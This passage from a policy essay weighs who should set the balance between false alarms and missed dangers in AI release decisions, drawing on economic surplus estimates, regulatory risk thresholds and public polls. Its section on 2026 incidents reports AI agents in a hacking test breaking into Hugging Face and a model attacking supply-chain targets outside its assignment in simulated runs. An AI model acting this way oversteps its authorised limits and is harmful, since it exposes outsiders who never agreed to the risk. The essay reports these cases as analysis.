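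Users also vary widely around the average. Half of them would give up access for about $11.40 a month, less than a tenth of the average. About 12% refused even $500. If each of their valuations is counted as exactly $500, this group accounts for nearly half of the total value. Richer people don't seem to gain much more, since the researchers found only a weak link between income and how much users valued the tools.

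Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, reach a similar conclusion from different evidence. They studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Annual retention rates ranged from 20% to 45% across the main providers, and customers switched more often around major model releases. They infer that competition will hold prices down and leave consumers with a large share of the benefits, unless one provider reaches a quality its rivals can't match. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it leaves out business customers, who provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

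These findings complicate Shrader-Frechette's case for protecting the public. One of her premises is that the producers, users and implementers of a technology should bear most of its risks and costs because they receive most of its benefits. She contrasts these groups with the public. That contrast is reasonable for a pesticide that a few thousand farms use, but 56% of American adults use generative AI, so by her premise a majority of the public should bear some of the risks. The premise gives more support for protecting the about 91 million Americans aged 18 to 64 who don't use these tools, and perhaps the many users who gain only a little.

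She has other reasons that don't depend on who benefits. Members of the public usually have less information than a company and less money to protect themselves, and victims may have to prove what caused their injury. She also argues that protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits, and that a company that wrongly has to give up a safe technology loses mainly money. But with AI, a false alarm can also harm users, for instance by delaying a medical discovery.

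### Workers and people who don't use AI

People who don't use AI tools could still benefit if the tools made the economy more productive. Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effects on productivity and jobs appeared to be small so far. They also found that the boom in data centres had raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, so people who don't use AI may be paying more for computers.

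The economist Paul Krugman has called AI "a technology of, by and for oligarchs", with hardly any benefit to ordinary Americans. Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Krugman underestimates the construction jobs that data centres create and largely ignores the benefits to consumers, public finances and the wider economy. The surplus estimates support Smith on benefits to users, but the Federal Reserve's findings support him less on benefits to non-users.

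Workers may get a smaller share of the gains than usual. Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie* summarises a study in which Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared American industries that were more and less exposed to AI between 2017 and 2024. Workers received about 29% of the additional output linked to AI, compared with about 60% of output across the economy. Employment rose where AI helped people do their work. Where AI could do tasks independently, employment didn't change significantly but total wages fell. The firms that used AI therefore kept most of the gain, which fits Shrader-Frechette's view that implementers are among those who benefit.

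Larger losses are possible. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, modelled three scenarios up to 2030, which are not forecasts. In the most extreme, economic growth rises to 15% a year, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* models a country that imports its AI, and identifies conditions under which displaced workers are worse off while the fees go abroad. People in such a country might have no say over the developer as voters or shareholders.

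### Who bore the dangers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

In Hansson's terms, OpenAI decided to run the test and expected to benefit from the results. Hugging Face was exposed, and it can't have agreed to the risk, since it discovered the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. OpenAI also bore some of the consequences, announcing in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

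OpenAI was still testing these agents, so a rule that applied only at release would not have protected Hugging Face. A developer also has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers when it decides how to test a model, and that decision can put outsiders at risk.

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a second case, involving a then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. These were software supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on.

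The institute had simulated everything, so no one was harmed, but the result helps show who would be exposed if a model did this outside a test. The first victim could be the maintainer of a small piece of shared software, who may be an unpaid volunteer and may never have used the model. Everyone who installs the software could be next. The 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often such an attack would happen in ordinary use, where the safeguards would be on.

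Two cases can't establish how the harms of AI divide between developers and everyone else, especially when one is a simulation, but they do show that a developer's decision can expose people who had no part in it. Some victims may also find out much later than Hugging Face, which could detect an attack on its own systems within days. A volunteer maintainer or a small hospital might not be able to do that. Shrader-Frechette describes how, after a toxic chemical got into cattle feed in Michigan in 1973, local officials denied the farmers' claims, detailed newspaper reports took about two years to appear, and nine million people ate contaminated meat.

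### Three claims about developers' gains

The complaint that developers gain most can mean three things:

- each founder or major investor gains more than any ordinary person does
- developers gain more than everyone else put together
- developers gain more from a release than they would lose from a missed danger

The evidence for the first claim is strong, at least for Anthropic. Its founders hold about $20 billion each, while the average American user gains about $1,500 a year from all AI tools and the median user about $140.

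The evidence doesn't support the second. American consumers' estimated surplus for one year is $183 billion, and Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting staff options. The share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the surplus stayed at $183 billion a year, it would add up to $1.5 trillion in about eight years. This comparison leaves out users in other countries and business customers, but also every other developer and all the harms.

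Whether the third claim holds depends on the kind of danger. If a missed danger would mostly harm outsiders, as in a cyberattack on other companies, the developer may well gain more from release than it would lose. If the danger is a catastrophe that could kill the founders and wipe out their shares, the founders also have a great deal to lose, though they would lose no more in personal safety than anyone else.

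But the third claim is enough to bias a decision, even if the other two are false. Suppose a founder would lose $2 billion if the company withheld a safe model and $1 billion if it released a dangerous one. The founder's personal cost ratio is 0.5, so a purely selfish founder would release the model unless the chance of danger was above 67%. Other people's gains, however large, don't affect this calculation.

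A milder imbalance can also change the decision. In the following invented case, the developer would lose ten times as much from a missed danger as from a false alarm, and other people would lose more from either mistake than the developer would.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed danger | Cost ratio | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | 10 | 9.1% |
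| Everyone else | $0.7 billion | $97 billion | 139 | 0.7% |
| Total | $1 billion | $100 billion | 100 | 0.99% |

At a 3% chance of danger, the developer does better by releasing the model, although withholding it would result in lower total costs. The developer is biased towards release because it bears 30% of the cost of a false alarm but only 3% of the cost of a missed danger.

Competition probably makes the difference larger. The surplus estimates measure what users would lose if all AI tools disappeared, but when one company withholds one model, its customers can use a rival's. Egan and colleagues found that consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so most users would lose only the improvement the new model offered. The developer could lose those customers. This would matter a lot to the developer but add little to the total cost of a false alarm, because much of the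 developer's loss would be its rivals' gain.

Developers do not always follow their financial interests. Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, around the time its founders had a great deal of money at stake. But a large stake can bias honest people, particularly when the evidence is unclear and they have to decide whether a model "might" have crossed a threshold.

A company can reduce its bias towards release by giving power to people who don't gain from releases. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, but the five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they don't have the founders' reason to favour release. However, none of Anthropic's five share classes gives a vote to people who are exposed to its models but own no shares.

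## Letting experts and regulators set the costs

Developers have a financial reason to set the cost ratio too low, and most people lack the time and data to work one out. Supporters of the expert account would therefore have specialists and regulators set it, treating an AI system like any other hazard. They would estimate its harms and benefits, express both in the same units and choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

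### The case for experts

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a way for experts to find the public's own standard without asking anyone. Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. An analyst could therefore study accident statistics to learn which risks people accept, a method called *revealed preferences*. Starr drew three tentative conclusions:

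- people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones
- they judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease
- the risk they accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable

These rules, which a regulator could have used directly, did not hold up. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the involuntary curve rested on only three activities. The two curves crossed, so the data did not support a fixed factor of 1,000 between them. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Accident statistics also include risks that people misjudged, so they are weak evidence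 of what people knowingly accepted.

A better argument for experts is that the public misjudges risks. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm, legislation and uncertain science lead regulators to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. He wanted a small corps of experienced civil servants, shielded from day-to-day politics, to set priorities across agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and that strong emotion can make them ignore its probability. He recommended cost-benefit analysis to correct these errors.

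The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi similarly argued in *Risk Within Reason* (1990) that society gave too much weight to vivid but improbable dangers such as terrorism and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to cars and diet. If they are right, the public may want missed AI dangers to count for too much relative to false alarms.

Inconsistent spending can lead to avoidable deaths. If a government spends $50 million on a rule that prevents one death, when another programme could prevent a death for every $1 million, moving the money would save 49 more people. In 1986 John Morrall, a White House economist, published a much-cited table in which the cost of preventing one death ran from about $100,000 for a car safety rule to $72 billion for a workplace limit on formaldehyde. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling later pointed out that many of the costliest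 rules had never taken effect, and that Morrall's treatment of future deaths had inflated their cost per death prevented. The real spread was smaller than the table suggested, but comparing rules can still show where the same money would save more lives.

Supporters of the expert account conclude that regulators should treat similar risks the same way. Koessler and colleagues apply this to AI, where a regulator can use the same limit, in expected deaths or dollars, for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each may unknowingly tolerate more risk in one area than in the other.

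Experts may also notice victims of false alarms whom the public overlooks. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. If a model would have raised incomes or sped up the discovery of a drug, delaying it could also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the people who died.

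### Mistakes and preferences

Some people who react strongly to a danger have the probability right but care about something the expert's calculation leaves out. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares situations that each expose 1,000 people to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. In one, each person's fate is independent of the others', as with heart disease. In another, a single event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 1,000. The expected number of deaths is one in both, so a regulator who counts only expected deaths would treat them as equally urgent.

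She gives two reasons people might want to deal with the single event first. They may dislike large numbers of deaths from one cause. Economists usually accept this as rational, although critics object that it values people more when they die together. People may also dislike a collective fate that none of those exposed can influence. Experts often call this second attitude irrational, but she thinks it may be easier to defend ethically. An engineered pandemic would raise both concerns.

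Experts can correct someone who thinks a 3% danger is a 30% danger, but they don't have the same standing to correct someone who accepts the 3% figure and thinks 1,000 deaths in one attack are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

### The price of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysts need to compare deaths with money, so they use the *value of a statistical life*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life for this group.

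That is also the current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes the ideal method, in which each household sends in a ballot stating the most it would pay for a programme. In practice, analysts mostly infer the value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, which is difficult to separate from the rest of the wage. When Otway and Cohen subtracted basic pay from miners' wages, Starr's third-power relationship became nearly a straight line.

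Officials at the US Department of Transportation chose the department's value of a statistical life, which was first set at $2.5 million in 1993. *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), a department memo that revisited the subject, carried the names of a transport policy official and the department's General Counsel.

The model with a 3% chance of danger illustrates the effect of the figure. Suppose the model would kill 1,000 people if it is dangerous, and withholding it would lose $300 million if it is safe. Releasing it has an expected loss of 30 deaths, and withholding it has an expected loss of $291 million.

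| Value of a life | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from withholding | Cost ratio | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $240 million | $291 million | 27 | release |
| $9.7 million | $291 million | $291 million | 32 | no difference |
| $14.2 million | $426 million | $291 million | 47 | withhold |

An analyst who kept the $300 million but took the value of a life from an older row of the department's table would release the model if they used the 2015 figure of $9.6 million, but withhold it if they used the 2016 figure of $9.9 million.

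The answer also depends on when the deaths would happen. Analysts usually *discount* future costs, which means counting them for less the later they fall. In guidance from 2003, the White House budget office tells US agencies to use rates of 3% and 7% a year. If the 1,000 deaths would come ten years after release, the expected loss from releasing falls from $426 million to $317 million at 3%, and to $217 million at 7%. Switching from 3% to 7% changes the better choice from withholding the model to releasing it. The budget office took both rates from returns on investments, which don't show whether a death in ten years is less bad than a death today.

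Another objection to the method is that it adds everyone's gains and losses together. Linnerooth-Buyer explains that a project passes if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. This is why the release in the earlier example passed despite the software maintainers' losses. She also notes that a person's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a risk, but not what they would demand for accepting it. Regulators would usually get a higher number if they asked people what they would demand instead of what they would pay, and the gap between the two answers grows with the risk.

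### White House review

US presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 set the basic procedure. Agencies send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, and explain why the benefits justify the costs.

President Trump changed this system in 2025. In January he told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to bring the combined cost of their new rules and repeals below zero for that year. He also restored the 2003 guidance, which uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, in place of a 2023 version that used 2%. In February he extended White House review to independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

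Unlike cost-benefit analysis, the limit on total cost ignores benefits. Suppose an agency wanted to require developers to withhold models like the one in the example. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, the rule would prevent an expected loss of $426 million at a cost of $291 million. It would pass a cost-benefit test, but the agency would still have to save $291 million elsewhere. An agency can therefore estimate the costs of both errors carefully and still have to act as if false alarms were worse than it estimated.

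### Safety goals and tolerable limits

Some regulators limit the risk without putting a price on each death. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for people who live near nuclear plants. Reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to their risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than a thousandth to their risk of dying of cancer. At the 2003 cancer death rate the Wildavskys give, the second goal allows about two extra deaths a year per million people. No calculation shows that a thousandth is small enough. The commissioners made that judgment after publishing earlier goals in 1983 and consulting the public.

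Regulators often need a measure that engineers can check more easily than deaths. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Commission's requirement that designers show a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Much like a capability threshold for AI, that limit stands in for harm that nobody can measure directly.

Britain's two nuclear limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, go back to limits that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, published in 1988 and revised in 1992. When a risk falls between the two, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop adding precautions only when the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

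This rule favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. If a life is valued at $8 million, withholding the example model costs $291 million and prevents an expected loss of $240 million, so a cost-benefit analyst would release it. A British regulator might still withhold it, because a cost 1.2 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

Limits for large accidents vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. The British authorities ruled out anything above 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances. If all of the example model's danger fell within one year, its 3% would be 300 times that limit. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills 1,000 people to be 10,000 times less likely than one that kills ten,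 although it kills only 100 times as many.

| Figure | Who chose it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million per statistical life | US Department of Transportation officials | Mostly the extra pay for dangerous jobs, updated for prices and incomes |
| Discount rates of 3% and 7% | White House budget office | Returns on government debt and on private capital |
| A thousandth of other accident and cancer risks | Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A judgment about what is insignificant |
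| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year | UK Health and Safety Executive | Partly the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving |
| 1 in a million over a lifetime of exposure to pollution | US Environmental Protection Agency, following the Food and Drug Administration | A search for a number that was essentially zero |

No legislature voted on the first four figures. Legislators had usually set a general aim, such as Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, and left the number to officials. Regulators have also copied limits from other industries or countries, and Koessler and colleagues think most of them have done so. Several regulators may therefore use the same number because one of them once chose it.

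### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds now, but they consider regulators the more legitimate authors because much of the harm falls on outsiders. They suggest three steps:

1. Define the likelihood and severity of harm that is unacceptable.
2. Trace the ways in which a model could cause that harm.
3. Set capability thresholds at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

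Whoever sets the risk threshold is choosing a cost ratio, and must also say which dangers the limit covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. They later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined, which was about as strict.

Copying another industry's number is risky because AI may bring different benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators may need a full cost-benefit analysis, which few have attempted. Maritime regulators did one by working out from aviation how much benefit justifies one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would not suit AI, because if consumers receive many times what developers earn, as the surplus estimates suggest, it would greatly understate the harm of false alarms.

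Later work keeps the idea of thresholds but disagrees about who should set them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers still mostly rely on capabilities, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to price. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that the board of a single development project set the thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that setting acceptable failure rates "cannot be accomplished by engineers or left to self-certification". It proposes a public deliberation, with standards bodies turning the results into technical rules. Yet the precedent it offers is aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, which came from a consensus among experts.

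*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes growing support for *red lines*, limits that no benefit could justify crossing. In the threshold formula, a red line makes the cost ratio infinite and the decision threshold 0%. Applied literally, this rule would stop a developer from ever releasing anything, because no test can rule out danger completely. A workable red line therefore has to forbid something observable, such as a particular capability or use, and somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed it.

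The European Commission's AI Office has asked a related question about testing, namely how much of it regulators may demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, report the results of its workshops, writing in a personal capacity. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. For an AI evaluation, they interpret these as follows:

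- **Suitable:** the evaluation gives enough information about the risk.
- **Necessary:** no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome.
- **Balanced:** the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

They apply the test to three ways of measuring whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it points the model towards the flaws, so success on it is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and CyberGym is more thorough and apparently the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the model does well, because a model that fails an easy version is unlikely to succeed at a realistic one.

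Mougan and colleagues weigh information against burden, rather than false alarms against missed dangers, and leave the final balance to "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". But that judgment also depends on a cost ratio. In the worked example, a perfect test would prevent both errors and be worth up to $291 million if a life is valued at $14.2 million, or up to $240 million if a life is valued at $8 million. A test that cost $260 million would be proportionate at the higher value and excessive at the lower one.

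### Objections and replies

Critics such as Shrader-Frechette object that technical experts have no special knowledge of how bad a harm is. A virologist knows how a pathogen spreads, but not how much risk of an outbreak is worth accepting to avoid delaying medicines. The Wildavskys report surveys in which political outlook and trust in institutions predicted people's views of a technology's risk better than knowledge of its hazards did. This was true of risk assessors as well as the public.

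Cost-benefit analysts can reply that they don't use their own values, because they base the price of a life on what ordinary people will pay for safety or accept in wages for risky work. This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that experts impose their tastes. Analysts still decide whether to ask what people would pay or what they would accept, whether deaths in a catastrophe count extra, and which discount rate to use. In the worked example, changing the discount rate alone reversed the decision.

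The probabilities are also poorly supported, because AI has little accident history and analysts must depend on models and expert judgment. If the evidence showed only that the chance of danger was between 1% and 8%, as in the earlier example, the expected loss would be between $142 million and $1,136 million from release, and between $276 million and $297 million from withholding. Neither option has the lower expected loss across the whole range. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) surveys five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and partly credits risk modelling for their improved safety. It recommends better-calibrated expert judgment for AI.

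Uncertain probabilities would be just as much of a problem for a parliament or a citizens' panel, so they give little reason to prefer either to experts. They do give a reason not to base a decision on one calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform release decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

A third complaint is that few AI experts are independent of the industry. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, for example, discloses that the spouse of one of its three authors held equity in a frontier AI company, and the 2026 proportionality paper discloses one author's equity in Irregular, an AI security company. Such interests don't make an argument wrong. Companies also hold most of the information about what their models can do, so a regulator without its own staff and access may have to rely on the estimates of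 the firm it regulates.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, require outside assessors and divide each forecast into steps. For a biological attack, different assessors would separately judge how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring materials, production, formulation and release. This would make it hard for any one assessor to steer the final answer, but it would not protect against a bias they all share. If the forecast multiplies five probabilities and every assessor understates theirs by a fifth, the result is about a third of what it should be.

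### What expertise can settle

Specialists can settle questions of fact and consistency. They can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, say how far to trust the estimate, and work out which decision follows from a given cost ratio. If a regulator uses a ratio of 27 for chemical plants and 1,000 for AI, specialists can challenge the regulator to explain the difference.

Experts can't learn from technical training how many lost benefits equal one death, or how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. Regulators decide such things, but their right to do so comes from the law that assigns them the task. The nuclear commissioners could adopt their thousandth because the president had appointed them, the Senate had confirmed them and Congress had made their agency responsible for nuclear safety. A panel of reactor physicists with the same knowledge could only have advised them. According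 to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major jurisdiction had taken regulatory action to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by April 2026. AI experts who propose a cost ratio can therefore only advise, as the physicists could, and whoever adopts their proposal needs authority from another source.

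## Letting the public decide by democratic means

A regulator's authority to set the cost ratio usually comes from a law, and in a democracy the authority to make laws comes from voters. On the democratic account, voters should therefore make the final decision on the ratio, either directly or through representatives they can remove.

The decision whether to release an AI model applies to everyone. Two well-informed people whose cost ratios differ may want opposite decisions about the same model, and one of them must live with the other's choice. Supporters of the democratic account conclude that everyone who must live under the rule should have an equal part in making it.

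*Democratising Risk* similarly argues that scholars who study existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) should state their moral assumptions openly and democratise their judgements. One reason it gives is that experts can recommend responses that do more harm than good.

### Four democratic methods

Voters can influence the cost ratio in several ways, and some suit a number better than others.

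| Method | Who decides | What it can best settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election and legislation | Representatives | Limits on the ratio, and who sets it | Voters choose between whole programmes, so they can't vote on AI alone |
| Delegation to an agency | Officials acting under a statute | The ratio itself, within the statute's limits | A vague statute leaves officials to choose the values |
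| Referendum | All voters | A yes-or-no question, such as a ban | Whoever writes the question shapes the answer |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected members of the public, after hearing evidence | A recommended ratio or range | Members have no authority over anyone else unless a legislature gives it to them |

Legislatures have occasionally decided for themselves how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. In 1958 the US Congress prohibited food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever their benefits. This in effect treated missing a carcinogen as infinitely worse than a false alarm. The rule became less practical as chemists learned to detect smaller traces, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from it.

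Austria held a referendum in 1978 on whether to start up a completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted against, and the plant never opened. A referendum can likewise decide whether to release a particular AI system, but it is a poor way to set the ratio between the costs of missed dangers and false alarms. If a ballot offered ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000, each might fall short of a majority.

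Legislators can also decide who may set the ratio without setting it themselves. In July 2025 the US Senate considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI, which would have denied some federal funding to states that passed them. Many people saw the moratorium as a win for AI companies, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. States kept the power to decide how cautious to be, and the Senate took no position on what they should decide.

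For AI releases, a legislature could combine these methods. Suppose a law required a ratio of at least 100 for any danger that could kill more than 1,000 people, and told an agency to choose the exact figure after consulting a citizens' assembly. Whether the agency chose 100 or 500, it would have to withhold the model with a 3% chance of danger, because the elected legislature had ruled out any ratio low enough to allow its release.

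### What Americans told pollsters

Polls are the quickest way to find out what the public wants, and by late 2026 pollsters had often asked Americans about AI safety and speed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to 최's Korean news report, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

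A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites these figures without giving the exact questions, the sample or the date. Even with those details, the 63% would be hard to interpret because it covers two pauses at once, and someone who mainly dislikes data centres might have said yes.

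The Pew Research Center asked a different question and found that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, according to Demand Progress, an advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws. A person could want more control over AI in hiring or medicine, for example, without having a view on how fast companies should release new models.

Answers also depend on the choices pollsters offer. The results below come from Quinnipiac, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

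| Poll | Date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | For or against a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% for, 16% against, 17% unsure |
| Fox News | 12 to 15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
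| Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% would stop work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow down |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026, US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Verasight found more than twice as much support for a pause as Quinnipiac found for stopping. The polls were a year apart and described different kinds of AI, but part of the gap is probably because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the US had to develop it faster than China.

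### Why the polls give no cost ratio

Dividing Quinnipiac's 86% by its 9% gives about ten supporters for each opponent. This ratio doesn't mean that Americans think a missed danger is about ten times as bad as a false alarm, because all 86% might think it only slightly worse, or a million times worse.

The question also leaves out how much AI development would slow. Someone who would accept a three-month delay for independent testing might refuse a ten-year one, and both fit the wording.

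A more serious problem is that people may favour caution either because they have a high cost ratio or because they think danger is likely. Suppose two people both want to withhold a model until it has passed independent tests. One puts the chance of danger at 20%, so her answer shows only that her ratio is above 4. The other puts it at 0.1%, so his ratio must be above 999. If better evidence persuaded both that the chance was 1%, he would still want to withhold the model, but she might not.

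The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The poll asked about AI's possible benefits in separate questions, so respondents didn't have to say how much benefit they would give up to avoid a given risk.

People may also want things that conflict. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, and 최 reports that 69% thought it important to stay competitive with China. A policy-maker who has to choose between the two needs to know which one people would give up, and how much of it. Researchers can design surveys and panels to find that out. The existing polls are less precise, but they are good evidence that most Americans want AI companies to be more cautious than they think the companies are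 now.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

One prominent proposal would give the public a veto. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories called for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in".

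These two conditions roughly match the two quantities in a release decision. Scientists would judge the probability of danger, and the public would judge whether it was low enough given the stakes.

The signatories don't all stress the same condition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". On that view, scientific consensus is the more important condition. Yoshua Bengio, another computer scientist, says in the same announcement that the public needs a much stronger say in decisions about the future. If that is the aim, the public could reject a system that scientists considered safe, perhaps because it would put most people out of work.

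The statement doesn't specify how strong the buy-in must be, whose it must be, or who would certify it. The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside it, but the poll measured opinion before either condition had been met. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that the poll surveyed 2,000 American adults. Hardin reports that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes too far, because someone can want both regulation and a race with China. The 64% might also change their minds if scientists agreed.

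To turn "strong public buy-in" into a test, a government would have to settle several matters in advance:

- **Who is asked.** *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by one of the signatories, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. An American vote would not meet that standard.
- **When they are asked.** Voters would need the scientists' estimate of the remaining danger, and some account of the benefits, before they could judge whether the danger was acceptable.
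- **What share is enough.** If 55% were in favour, 20% against and 25% unsure, a two-thirds rule would pass among people with an opinion, at 73%, and fail among all adults.
- **How the answer counts.** A poll commits nobody to anything. A referendum or a vote in the legislature would make someone responsible for the result.

Any rule that keeps a ban in place until enough people agree to lift it favors caution. With a two-thirds requirement, 34% of voters could keep a safe system off the market indefinitely. Someone who thinks a missed danger would be catastrophic may find this reasonable, but the voting rule gives missed dangers much more weight than false alarms, and somebody has to choose that rule.

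### Minorities, ignorance, money and foreigners

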